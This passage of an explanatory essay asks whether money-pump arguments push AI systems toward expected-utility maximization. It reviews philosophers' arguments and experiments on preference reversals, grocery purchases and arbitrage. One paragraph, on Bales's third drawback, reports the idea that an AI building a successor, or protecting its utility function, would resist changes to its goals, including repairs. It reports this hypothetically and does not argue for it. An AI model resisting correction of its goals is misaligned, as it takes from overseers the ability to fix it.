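# Do money-pump arguments force AI toward expected-utility maximization when exploitation is costly?

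## The money-pump argument and the forecast it supports

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent who makes it, that ends in a sure loss by the agent's own preferences. Suppose someone can take coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. They can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when they can't taste a difference, they prefer less sugar. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer the sweeter coffee. So they prefer one lump to two, two lumps to three, and three lumps to one. This is called a preference cycle.

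Suppose this person has the one-lump cup and is offered three swaps at 1 penny each. They accept all three, exchanging one lump for three, then three for two, then two for one. They end up with the cup they started with and are 3 pence poorer. Their preferences haven't changed, so the same three offers should work again.

The example of the coffee drinker comes from *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), in which the philosopher Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Some writers on artificial intelligence use them to predict that capable AI systems should end up acting as expected-utility maximizers. They reason that a system with inconsistent preferences would lose money or other resources, and that either the system or its surroundings would sooner or later stop the loss. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), the mathematician Levine gives a current and careful version,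 on which competition "may" over time select for agents that are well modelled as maximizing an objective, even if nobody designed them that way.

But the prediction comes true only if something makes the agent pay. In the coffee case, that is an exploiter, a party that profits by offering trades the agent accepts because its preferences are inconsistent. The exploiter has to know about the cycle, own the cups, and think 3 pence per cycle is worth the effort.

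### Expected utility and the four axioms

Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives an average gain of 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4 = £3. Expected-utility theory replaces pounds with utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome. If the £4 is the agent's bus fare home, winning might have a utility of 6 and losing a utility of −8. The expected utility is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1, so the agent sensibly turns down the bet even though it makes money on average. In general, an act's expected utility is found by multiplying the agent's degree of belief in each way the world might be by the utility of what the act would bring about in that case, then adding the results.

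Expected-utility maximization means choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, or choosing as if one did. The forecast about AI concerns the "as if" version, so it can be true of a system that has no explicit utility function.

Four axioms, or conditions on preferences, characterize an agent of this kind:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is never simply without a ranking.
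- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. The coffee drinker fails here.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough. Nothing is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.
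- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of some third thing into both.

Below, coherence means having preferences and beliefs that satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, and incoherence means violating any of them. The equivalent of a money pump for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss for the person who accepts them. Someone who thinks heads is 60% likely and tails is 70% likely will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 on heads and 70p for a ticket worth £1 on tails. Whoever sells them both tickets collects £1.30, pays out £1, and keeps 30p however the coin lands.

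Representation theorems are easily confused with money-pump arguments. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical representation theorem, an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms has a utility function such that it prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem is pure mathematics that involves no trade, loss or exploiters, and it gives no reason to satisfy the axioms. A money-pump argument is meant to supply that reason by constructing trades in which an agent that violates an axiom would give something up and get nothing in return. One can accept the theorem and still doubt that such trades will ever happen.

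A money pump can exploit preferences that violate independence, even ones that many people find reasonable. In the 2019 Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, adapts a famous experiment called the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair preceded by a coin flip, where heads means getting nothing. No utility function fits both preferences because, if getting nothing has zero utility, the first requires $1 million to have more than nine-tenths the utility of $5 million, and the second requires it to have less.

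The pump uses a switch that starts in the position giving a 50% chance of $1 million. The subject pays a penny to move it to the position giving a 45% chance of $5 million. A coin flip then decides whether the game continues. It lands tails, so the subject is still in the game and now chooses between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million. The subject pays another penny to move the switch back, and is two pennies worse off than if they had left it alone. If the coin had landed heads, the game would have ended and the subject would have lost the first penny for nothing.

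### Agents that look ahead

One reply is that the victim should have foreseen the pump, and this works against the simple version. A coffee drinker who knows all three offers in advance can work out that accepting the second swap would lead them to accept the third, leaving them with their original cup and 3 pence less. They would rather have three lumps for a penny, so they take the first swap and refuse the second. They avoid the pump, having paid a penny for a cup they like better than their original.

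Gustafsson changes the order of the offers so that the pump works even on someone with foresight. In his Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter first asks for a penny to go away. If the coffee drinker refuses, the exploiter will offer two lumps for their one. If they refuse that as well, the exploiter will offer three lumps for their one, and then stop. This version relies on foresight, because the drinker decides whether to pay by reasoning backward from the last offer. They would accept that offer and take the three lumps. Refusing the middle offer would therefore leave them with three lumps, and since they prefer two to three, they would accept it. This means that refusing to pay the penny would leave them with two lumps. They would rather have one lump and be a penny down, provided the preference for one lump over two is worth at least a penny to them. So they pay, and finish with the cup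 they already had.

A similar rearrangement exploits the Allais chooser. They hold the 45% chance of $5 million and foresee that, if the coin lands tails, they will swap it for the certain $1 million, which turns their prospect into the gamble they like less. So they pay in advance to lock in the prospect they hold, which they could have kept for free by refusing every offer. If the preferences stay the same after small changes in wealth, a longer chain of offers makes a cyclic agent pay more than $1 million at the first step. In theory, then, there is no limit to the extractable loss (the most an exploiter could take because of a given incoherence, before subtracting the exploiter's own costs).

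An agent can also avoid exploitation by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, which lets it keep its cup and its money. Gustafsson thinks this fails as a defence of the preferences. Sticking to the plan means choosing against what one prefers at the moment of choice, and an agent that revises its preferences so as to stick to the plan has conceded that the old ones were defective. This argument may be right about rationality, but it is much less helpful for predicting what machines will do. A machine that follows a fixed policy of refusing suspicious sequences of trades loses nothing, so it has no incentive to change its preferences, even if they are irrational.

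Gustafsson is explicit that money pumps only have to be possible. In his view, whether someone is rational should not depend on which situations they happen to meet, so it is irrelevant that a person may never encounter a pump. Nor is the argument meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful. This is a reasonable view of rationality, but the forecast about AI is a causal claim, so it depends heavily on how likely an AI is to meet a pump and how much it would lose. The philosophical argument can't support the forecast without additional empirical premises.

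The money pumps also don't support all four axioms equally well. Gustafsson builds them for transitivity, for independence and, on more contested assumptions, for completeness. For continuity, he offers what he calls "almost" a money-pump argument. Someone who violates continuity might prefer two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but refuse any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. This person will pay the same fixed sum to remove a 1% risk of death, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller risk. Each payment buys something the person wants, and there is no guaranteed loss.

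### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the forecast first. In the abstract of *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), he claimed that self-improvement causes systems to converge on an architecture drawn from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. A year later, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) extended the claim to sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". It predicted that, unless someone counteracts the tendency, these systems will represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour.

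Omohundro explains the mechanism most clearly in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Adversaries have an incentive to find such flaws and take money from whoever has them, so markets push agents toward rationality, and natural selection does the same to species. Omohundro concedes that economics and evolution only put pressure on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting. He argues that a self-improving AI will go further. It will examine its own structure and consider every possible vulnerability, including those nobody has yet exploited, and it will have an incentive to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

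The forecast originally relied mainly on the AI repairing itself, and only secondarily on exploiters. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, added that designers also have reasons to make systems consistent. His example is Iron Dome, the Israeli missile-defence system, which by his figures fires two $50,000 interceptors at each rocket it engages and must decide which rockets are worth intercepting. Those trade-offs affect lives and money, so the designers have strong reasons to make them consistently, even if no adversary pumps the system. The same essay estimates how much computation full consistency would take. With N time steps, S possible inputs and A possible actions, a straightforward computation of the best action takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N steps. That is 10^21 steps when all three are ten, and real environments are far larger. Omohundro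 concludes that systems will only approximate rational action, and will do so more closely as their computing resources grow.

Yudkowsky turned this into a more careful thesis in a 2015 Arbital entry, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. His cyclic agent pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 more to San Jose, and $50 more back to Berkeley. The agent can improve without knowing any theorem, as long as it, its programmers or its training process registers that $150 is gone and nothing was gained. Strong and general optimization should remove such behaviour wherever a clearly better alternative is easy to compute.

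Yudkowsky predicts that humans will not be able to name in advance any large violation of coherence that a very advanced agent will commit. He argues that any violation simple enough for a human to foresee is also simple enough for the agent to find and remove, and that any violation big enough for humans to care about is harmful enough to the agent to be worth removing. He does not predict perfect coherence, which he thinks would take too much computation for any bounded agent. Suppose B is a lemma that helps to prove a theorem A. A reasoner may give a low probability when asked about A alone, then notice the route to a proof when asked about A and B together and give a higher one, although A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. Even a very advanced reasoner will sometimes make this mistake.

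The first half of that reasoning seems sound for an agent that is better than humans at the relevant kind of thinking. The second half, on which the economic argument depends, is weaker, because a violation can be conspicuous without losing the agent any money. Survey researchers have recorded Allais choices over hypothetical millions for decades, and the respondents lost nothing by them. Yudkowsky lists this problem among his loopholes. He says there may be predictable incoherences that do the agent no damage and are not worth even a tiny amount of computing power to remove. He also allows that some kinds of optimization could produce a powerful agent while overlooking a particular incoherence, and that someone might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself. He advises developers not to make a system's safety depend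 on the assumption that it will become coherent.

People now disagree about how far the exceptions reach. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) assumes expected-utility maximization to study power-seeking, and calls this a substantive assumption. He mentions the argument that optimization eliminates all other agents as one possible justification, but is sceptical of it.

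### Three routes for the pressure

Money-pump losses can make an AI more coherent only if something responds to them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, distinguishes three ways this could happen. The agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences. The process that produces the agent, whether design or selection for success, may favour coherence. Or coherent agents may have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones.

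Her example of the first is an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, accepts an upgrade with morning classes at $7, and then takes $1 off for agreeing to go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original $5 membership. An outside observer could always invent a goal that this sequence serves perfectly, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function. But Grace argues that the program may have actual preferences, for a better membership and for more money, and weigh them inconsistently from one comparison to the next. If it does, and can notice the waste and change itself, it has a reason to change.

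Each route depends on different facts. Self-reform requires an agent that can inspect and edit its own preferences and cares enough to do so. Selection by makers or training requires a loss that shows up in whatever they measure, and training that never offers the three trades in sequence produces no such loss. Competition requires rivals who gain enough from the agent's mistakes, or avoid enough waste themselves, to displace it. Only competition resembles the money-pump story, and even it doesn't require an exploiter, because a firm that wastes fuel driving in circles can lose to one that doesn't without being tricked.

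Grace treats the first route in detail and expects the other two to be similar, though she says she has not thought them through. These forces create an incentive toward coherence, all else equal, but don't guarantee it, and she says nobody knows how strong they are. They have evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She notes that this is weak evidence about computers, which have overtaken biological evolution before and may be much easier or harder to reform.

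### Bales's case against avoidance

Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, separates the forecast into premises and challenges them one at a time. The first premise is that every axiom is supported by an exploitability argument, which shows that agents who violate the axiom can be led to a guaranteed loss. Continuity makes this premise false, or at least unsupported. Bales imagines an AI designed to promote wellbeing that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of that outcome, however remote, and so would violate continuity. But a swindler who offers to prevent infinite suffering for £100 would still have to persuade the AI that the offer is honest and is the best use of £100. This does limited damage to the forecast, because a defender can drop continuity and use a looser mathematical model, or keep continuity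 as a simplifying assumption.

His second premise, Avoidance, is that advanced AI will not be exploitable. The argument for it is that developers will put enormous effort into making systems competent, users and markets will keep the competent ones, and AI will help to improve AI. Exploitability interferes with competence, so this work should remove it. Bales accepts that the effort will make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but he denies that it will make them immune, because he thinks immunity has smaller benefits and larger downsides than it appears to have.

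Bales starts with some loose considerations that he does not regard as decisive. Successful institutions such as company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Intelligence may also make coherence harder. Researchers have observed that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, possibly because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

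The argument about benefits is stronger. Exploitation harms an agent only if it actually happens. For cyclic preferences to cause harm, someone usually has to know about them, want to exploit them, and be able to. If an AI has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Ordinary events can occasionally take an agent through a cycle without an exploiter, as with the taxi rides, but Bales thinks this justifies immunity only to the sequences that are likely to arise on their own.

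People rarely exploit one another by finding a cycle in someone's preferences. Employers use economic power, fraudsters give their victims false information, investors trade on a better understanding of the market, and states threaten force. An adversary who can't money-pump a perfectly coherent agent can use any of these methods instead, so satisfying the axioms protects the agent less than the word "unexploitable" suggests.

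Bales weighs these reduced benefits against three drawbacks. First, the effort spent making an AI's preferences coherent could have gone into teaching it finance, which might protect it better. Second, if an agent describes the world in enough detail, even acting as if it maximized expected utility is computationally intractable. Bales doesn't think this settles the matter, because the agent can use a coarser description or an approximation. But a coarser description loses detail, and a close approximation still takes computing power.

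The third drawback applies to an AI that is building its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor without the cycle has to lack one of those preferences. Say it prefers A to C. It will then pay to get A in place of C, even though the original AI prefers C. The original therefore has a reason to leave the cycle alone, assuming it cares about the outcomes themselves, whoever brings them about. Omohundro argued in his 2008 talk that AIs will protect their utility functions from change on much the same grounds. But an AI that wants to preserve its goals strongly enough to block tampering may also block the repairs that were supposed to make those goals coherent.

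Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to money pumps plausibly outweigh the benefits. He doesn't estimate the size of either, which would be hard to do, so his argument supports little more than plausibility. He also acknowledges in a footnote that an adversary who obtains an AI's source code might find exploitable preferences much more easily than anyone can find them in a human, which would make immunity more valuable. Still, the burden is on those who make the forecast to show that the pressure to avoid exploitation would push AI all the way to expected-utility maximization, and they have not shown this.

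Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that AI will be pushed toward approximating an agent that is immune to exploitation, especially in situations it is likely to encounter, and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view than it first appears, since neither expects perfect coherence and both expect common, damaging mistakes to disappear. They differ over incoherences that humans can easily describe but nobody can profitably exploit. Yudkowsky's main line of reasoning implies that an advanced agent will have removed these, unless they fall under his exception for harmless cases, while Bales's account gives little reason for them to disappear. If most incoherences turn out to be harmless, Yudkowsky's exception would cover more cases than his rule.

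### An illustration of what exploitation and repair cost

In an invented example, an agent with the coffee drinker's cycle loses 3 pence a round, so an exploiter who can run 10,000 rounds could take £300. But the exploiter first has to discover that the cycle exists and which offers trigger it. If that search costs £500, the exploiter would end up £200 down. An exploiter who knows this in advance never starts, so the agent's actual loss is zero even though its extractable loss is £300.

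Put generally, exploitation pays when the number of rounds, times the takings per round minus the exploiter's running cost per round, exceeds the one-off cost of finding the cycle. At 3 pence a round with no running costs, a £500 search pays for itself after 16,667 rounds. Small changes in the set-up move the result a long way:

| Situation | Extractable loss | Exploiter's costs | Exploiter's result |
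|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 10,000 rounds | £300 | £500 | −£200 |
| One agent, 20,000 rounds | £600 | £500 | +£100 |
| Two identical agents, 10,000 rounds each | £600 | £500 | +£100 |
| One agent, 20,000 rounds, each trade costing the exploiter 1p to arrange | £600 | £1,100 | −£500 |
| One agent that stops trading once it has lost £3 | £3 | £500 | −£497 |

If each trade costs an exploiter as much to arrange as it brings in, the exploiter can never recover the cost of finding the agent. The agent that stops at £3 still has cyclic preferences, but it has added a simple rule that makes them useless to anyone else.

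Repairing the cycle is worthwhile for the agent or its maker when the expected loss exceeds the cost of the repair. Suppose that finding and removing the cycle costs £50, and that the agent would lose £300 if someone ran the full 10,000 rounds. If the probability of that is one in ten, the expected loss is £30 and it makes sense to leave the cycle in place. If it is one in two, the expected loss is £150 and the repair is worthwhile. That probability depends on the exploiter's own costs and gains. If the search costs £500 and yields £300, no profit-seeking exploiter will attempt it, so the agent has no such exploitation to guard against. An agent may also run the cycle without an exploiter. If each lap costs it $150 in taxi fares, avoiding a single lap can cover the cost of the repair.

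Copying matters more for AI than for people because a developer may run a thousand copies of one model, all with the same preference cycle. If each copy can lose £300, an exploiter can extract £300,000 after a single £500 search, which makes exploitation very profitable. But if one £50 repair fixes every copy, repair is even more worthwhile, and the amount the exploiter extracts depends on how quickly the developer notices.

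## Money pumps run on laboratory subjects and measured in shoppers

Two bets are enough to build a money pump that works on people. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic gave a college student a pair of bets. Bet A had an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B had a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. Their average payoffs are almost equal, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. The student chose B over A three times. But when he had to price the bets, he put B at 400 points every time and A at 500, 650 and 550.

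Psychologists call this pattern preference reversal: people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. If a price measures how much someone wants a bet, the two answers conflict. In an interview after the experiment, Lichtenstein showed the student how she could use his answers to take points from him:

1. She sells him Bet A for 550 points, the price he last put on it.
2. She offers to swap it for Bet B. He prefers B, so he agrees.
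3. She buys Bet B from him for 401 points, one more than his price.

He now has no bet and 149 fewer points, and she can start again. The student saw the problem during the second step ("I'm losing money") but found it much harder to fix. To be safe, he would have to price A at 399 or less, which he felt was not its real value to him, or choose A over B, though he said he would not be happier playing A. By the end of the interview, he agreed that his answers were inconsistent but still hadn't decided which one to change.

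### How common reversals are, and what they consist of

Lichtenstein and Slovic first reported preference reversals in 1971, and *Preference Reversal* (Braga 2003) reviews the experiments that followed. In the original study's version with real payoffs, subjects chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of all responses, and did the opposite in only 5%. Random mistakes should produce both kinds of reversal, so this imbalance is the main evidence that the reversals are systematic.

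The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments openly designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They expected reversals to disappear once subjects played for real money, but the reversals persisted. Subjects who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 70% of the time when they played for money, and 56% of the time when they received a flat fee. Braga points out that the increase is partly an artefact, because subjects playing for money chose the safer bet less often. As a share of all choices, these reversals fell slightly, from 29% with a flat fee to 26% with real money.

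Some of this may still be noise. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz later reanalysed the existing data in *Preference Reversals* and found that incentives for truthful answers bring choices and prices closer together. With such incentives, a model in which people have stable preferences but make errors fits the data about as well as any model could.

A 1990 experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, which Braga describes, tested where the inconsistency comes from. Subjects also chose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. In 620 cases of reversal, the sum lay between the subject's two prices. Only 10% of these were true preference cycles, in which the subject chose the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over the money, and the money over the safer bet. In 84%, the subject chose the money over the long shot despite having priced the long shot higher. Most of the payoffs were imaginary,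 but a group with a chance of real payment behaved the same way. The most likely explanation is that people who set a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the odds.

Suppose someone prices the long shot at $5 and the safer bet at $3, and a stranger offers to sell them the long shot for $4. They would probably rather keep the $4, which would stop the pump at its first step. The pump works reliably only if the exploiter can hold people to their stated prices, and few people other than experimenters can do that.

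### Taking the money

In ordinary experiments on preference reversal, subjects lose very little by being inconsistent. The economist Harrison estimated the expected cost of inconsistency in one such experiment at 0.64 cents per decision. Braga thinks this is too low and shows that the true cost could easily be four times the figure calculated from prices alone, though that would still be only a few cents. In a money pump, the subject loses the whole gap between the prices they put on the two options.

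*Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) was the first of the experiments Braga reviews to take money from subjects for reversing their preferences. Subjects started with $7, chose between the bets in six pairs, and priced all twelve bets. They were not told about a pump, but they were told that the experimenter could make any trade with them that agreed with their answers. After they had answered everything, the experimenter ran the pump once for each pair on which they had reversed, selling them the bet they had priced higher, swapping it for the one they had chosen, and buying that one back at its lower price. Someone who chose the safer bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5 lost $2. Subjects then repeated all the tasks. A comparison group did both runs without a pump.

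| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per subject, with the pump | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Reversals per subject, without it | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Average gap between the two prices, with the pump | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Average gap between the two prices, without it | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Reversals fell by about a third among subjects who lost money to the pump and by about a tenth among the others. Braga concludes that exploitation makes people less inconsistent. This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The pumped group began with more reversals than the comparison group and ended with almost the same number, so part of the drop could be chance. The price gaps shrank by $1.50 with the pump and by $1.38 without it, so most of that improvement probably came from practice. After a full round of real losses, the average subject still reversed on more than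 one pair in four.

The pump was much more effective when it ran immediately after an inconsistent answer. In Chu and Chu's *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), each subject saw one pair at a time, stated a choice and two "fair" prices, and knew that they might have to trade on them. If the answers were inconsistent, the experimenter ran the pump once for real money and presented the same pair again. The next pair appeared only after the subject gave consistent answers.

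Of the 83 subjects, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they went through 1.7 rounds of losses on average before they stopped. On the second pair 16 subjects reversed, and on the third only 7 did. Those 7 included 1 of the 40 people who had already lost money to the pump and 6 of the 43 who hadn't.

This is fast learning, but Chu and Chu had designed the task so that subjects could lose money only by being inconsistent. Nobody played the bets, so a subject could avoid losses by following the rule "give the higher price to whichever bet I chose", whatever they really thought of the bets. Braga therefore doubts that we can learn much from the result about ordinary markets, where a person who states false preferences can end up with things they don't want.

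### What people learned

To test whether subjects had learned only to avoid one experimenter's trick, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, followed a pump with new tasks in which nobody could exploit the subjects. These tasks were hypothetical and involved experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that the learning carried over, and that its main effect was to lower the price people put on the long shot. This fits the 1990 diagnosis that most of the error was in that price.

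A follow-up that Cherry and Shogren published in 2007 found similar effects when subjects were taught about money pumps through hypothetical examples and lost no money. This is some support for Omohundro's idea that an agent can repair a weakness before anyone exploits it. An explanation was enough, at least for people who understood it and had a simple price to adjust. But both real and hypothetical money pumps also made subjects lower their prices for unlikely prizes outside the choosing-and-pricing task. Subjects seem to have learned to price unlikely prizes lower, rather than to check for consistency in general.

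Loomes and colleagues also question how often anyone outside a laboratory gets such a lesson. They argue that an obvious money pump in everyday life is usually a confidence trick, and that people protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail. These rules work just as well for someone with inconsistent preferences.

People might still learn consistency from markets without a money pump, but the evidence is mixed. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had subjects sell bets in repeated auctions. In the sealed-bid version with real money, Braga's figures imply that the two kinds of reversal together fell from 48% to 30% of all answers between the first and fifth rounds. The usual kind fell sharply, but the opposite kind became more common.

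Loomes and colleagues suspect that much of the fall came from copying. The price in these auctions was the second-lowest asking price. Subjects who saw it may have moved their own asking price toward it, which would mostly affect long shots, since people are least sure what those are worth. When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets that controlled for this, the gap between what people would pay for a bet and what they would accept for it shrank, but preference reversals did not decline. However, a field experiment by List and Millimet with more than 800 subjects found evidence that market experience makes preferences more consistent. So trading experience may help with some inconsistencies and not others, whereas an immediate loss to a money pump has a fairly dependable effect on the inconsistency that caused it.

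### A money pump index for groceries

Laboratory experiments show what happens when someone runs a money pump. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) uses supermarket records to estimate how much money a pump could extract from ordinary shoppers. It looks for violations of the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals that they like the first at least as much. If the second basket would have been cheaper, the purchase reveals that they prefer the first. A shopper violates the axiom when these comparisons form a loop that includes at least one strict preference.

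Suppose that in January coffee costs $3 a pack and tea costs $2, and a household buys 6 packs of coffee and 4 of tea for $26. In February the prices swap, and the household buys 4 packs of coffee and 6 of tea, again spending $26. Each month it buys more of the more expensive good. The February basket would have cost only $24 in January, so the January purchase reveals a preference for the January basket. But the January basket would have cost only $24 in February, so the February purchase reveals the opposite preference.

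A trader who could buy at both sets of prices would get the January basket for $24 at February prices and sell it to the household in January for $26. The trader would then do the same with the February basket, making $4 in total. The money pump index is this profit as a share of what the household spent:

index = [(26 − 24) + (26 − 24)] / (26 + 26) = 4/52 ≈ 7.7%

For a longer loop, the index adds up how much more the shopper spent at each step than the next basket in the loop would have cost at the same prices, then divides that sum by total spending on all the baskets in the loop. The result is the loss a money pump could extract from one violation, as a share of spending.

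As with Yudkowsky's taxi rides, the household loses money even without a trader. If it had swapped the two months' baskets, it would have paid $48 instead of $52 for the same groceries. To sell the household its January basket in January, a trader must already have bought it at February prices, so those prices must have occurred before or be available in another shop. Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character", and they don't take a position on whether real traders could drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. According to one theorem, competition between sellers would protect such consumers.

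Their data covered 494 households that shopped at four stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. The researchers grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods, giving 325 pairs to compare. They found that 395 households, or 80%, violated the axiom on at least one pair. Searching for loops of three or four periods added only one more household. The typical index was about 6%, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213. Few households had typical violations of more than 10%.

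Four in five households were inconsistent, but those households averaged only about 3 inconsistent pairs out of 325. The 6% figure is a share of spending in the periods that make up a violation, not of everything the household spent. Running the pump once on each of three pairs, at 6% of two monthly bills each time, would take roughly $77 from a household that spent about $5,500 on food over the two years, or 1.4% of that spending.

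Even these small violations may not be real. The records list shelf prices, but 14% of the transactions took place at a different price, mostly because of coupons. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for price errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, no violation was big enough to reject the hypothesis that the household was rational. Even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, they could reject it in only about 5% of cases. The test's design makes rejection too rare for it to show that these shoppers were coherent, but it does show that coupons could explain the violations.

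A simulation makes the raw count of violations look even less informative. When the researchers replaced each household's purchases with random ones, only 3 or 4 of the 494 simulated households violated the axiom. Real shoppers failed the test far more often, but this does not mean they were less rational. The size of the losses is a better guide to rationality than the number of violations.

### How hard is it to find a pump?

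With 26 periods there are about 4.4 × 10^25 possible loops. Echenique and colleagues could not check them all, so they checked only loops of up to four periods, of which there were fewer than 100,000. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proved that calculating a household's mean or median index over all its violations is computationally hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of purchases grows.

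Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, gives the proof. For the mean, it shows that anyone who could calculate the index quickly could also count all the loops in a network quickly, a problem already known to be hard. Someone with a set of purchases containing an unknown number of loops, N, could add one more loop with a known index, a, and calculate the mean, then change the extra loop's index to b and calculate the mean again. Because nothing else changes, the two means differ by (b − a)/(N + 1), so N can be calculated from that difference.

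An exploiter needs only one profitable loop, preferably the best, and has no use for the mean or the median, so the search need not be enormous. Smeulders shows that the time needed to find the loop with the highest index grows only slightly faster than the cube of the number of purchases. On the grocery data, finding the highest and lowest index for every household took a few seconds. The highest averaged about 9.4% and the lowest 3.4%. An exploiter with more time could have checked the pairs of purchases instead of using the algorithm, since all but one of the inconsistent households had a violation among their 325 pairs.

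The hardness result also concerns the worst case, and Smeulders leaves open whether the calculation becomes easy when the number of goods is fixed. Still, it suggests that fully auditing an agent's inconsistencies could take much more computation than finding one to exploit. Calculating the agent's average exposure is the harder problem, but an agent that only needs to remove its worst violation can use the same fast method as the exploiter.

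For shoppers, then, most of the search cost is in the data, not the computation. An exploiter needs a long record of what a household bought and the prices of everything else at the time, and some reason to think that the household will repeat the pattern. Trading adds further costs. To earn about $26 from a typical two-month violation, the exploiter has to buy, store and deliver roughly $400 worth of groceries, and the household has to be willing to buy them from a stranger. A supermarket already has the records and the groceries, but it charges everybody the same shelf price.

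The laboratory experimenters faced none of these obstacles. Their subjects gave them a complete list of choices and prices and had agreed in advance to trade on them. Subjects lost the money within minutes, all at once, and for an obvious reason. Chu and Chu's subjects changed their answers after fewer than two such losses on average. Berg and colleagues collected the losses only after eighteen decisions, and their subjects improved much less.

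The shoppers received no such signal. A receipt doesn't show what last month's basket would have cost today, and no trader exploited their inconsistent choices. Echenique and colleagues found no relation between the violations and time, so there is no sign that two years of weekly shopping reduced them. This is not a controlled comparison, and if the apparent violations mostly come from unrecorded coupons, there was little to correct. But if they are real, a typical household could have saved only about $77 in two years by removing them, and it would have had to compare every basket with the prices in 25 other months.

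## Twin shares and Palm: price gaps that arbitrage did not close

Many professional investors make a living by looking for inconsistent prices, whereas nobody was looking for inconsistent grocery shoppers. These investors practise arbitrage, which means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling the same or an equivalent asset where it is more expensive. In the textbook version, this takes no capital and carries no risk, because the sale pays for the purchase and the two holdings cancel out. Arbitrage is therefore very much like a money pump, and if it worked as described, no price gap could last.

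In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue that real arbitrage almost always needs capital and is usually risky. Their simplest example has two futures contracts, each for delivery of German government bonds with a face value of DM250,000 on the same later date. One contract trades in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. If the contracts are identical, an arbitrageur can buy in London, sell in Frankfurt, and expect to make DM5,000 whatever happens to the bonds' price.

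Before collecting the DM5,000, the arbitrageur has to put down deposits, called margin, of DM3,000 in London and DM3,500 in Frankfurt. If both prices then move to DM242,500, each exchange pays the arbitrageur DM2,500 and returns the deposit. But suppose the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000 while the London price doesn't change. The Frankfurt exchange then demands DM5,000 more in margin. The trade is still correct, and because the gap has doubled, it is more attractive to anyone who hasn't started it. An arbitrageur who can't raise the extra margin has to close the trade at a loss.

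Economists use "limits to arbitrage" to mean the costs, risks and capital constraints that stop traders from closing a price gap. The danger in the futures example is called noise trader risk. Noise traders, whose demand does not follow an asset's fundamental value, may push the price further from that value before it comes back.

### What happens when arbitrageurs use other people's money

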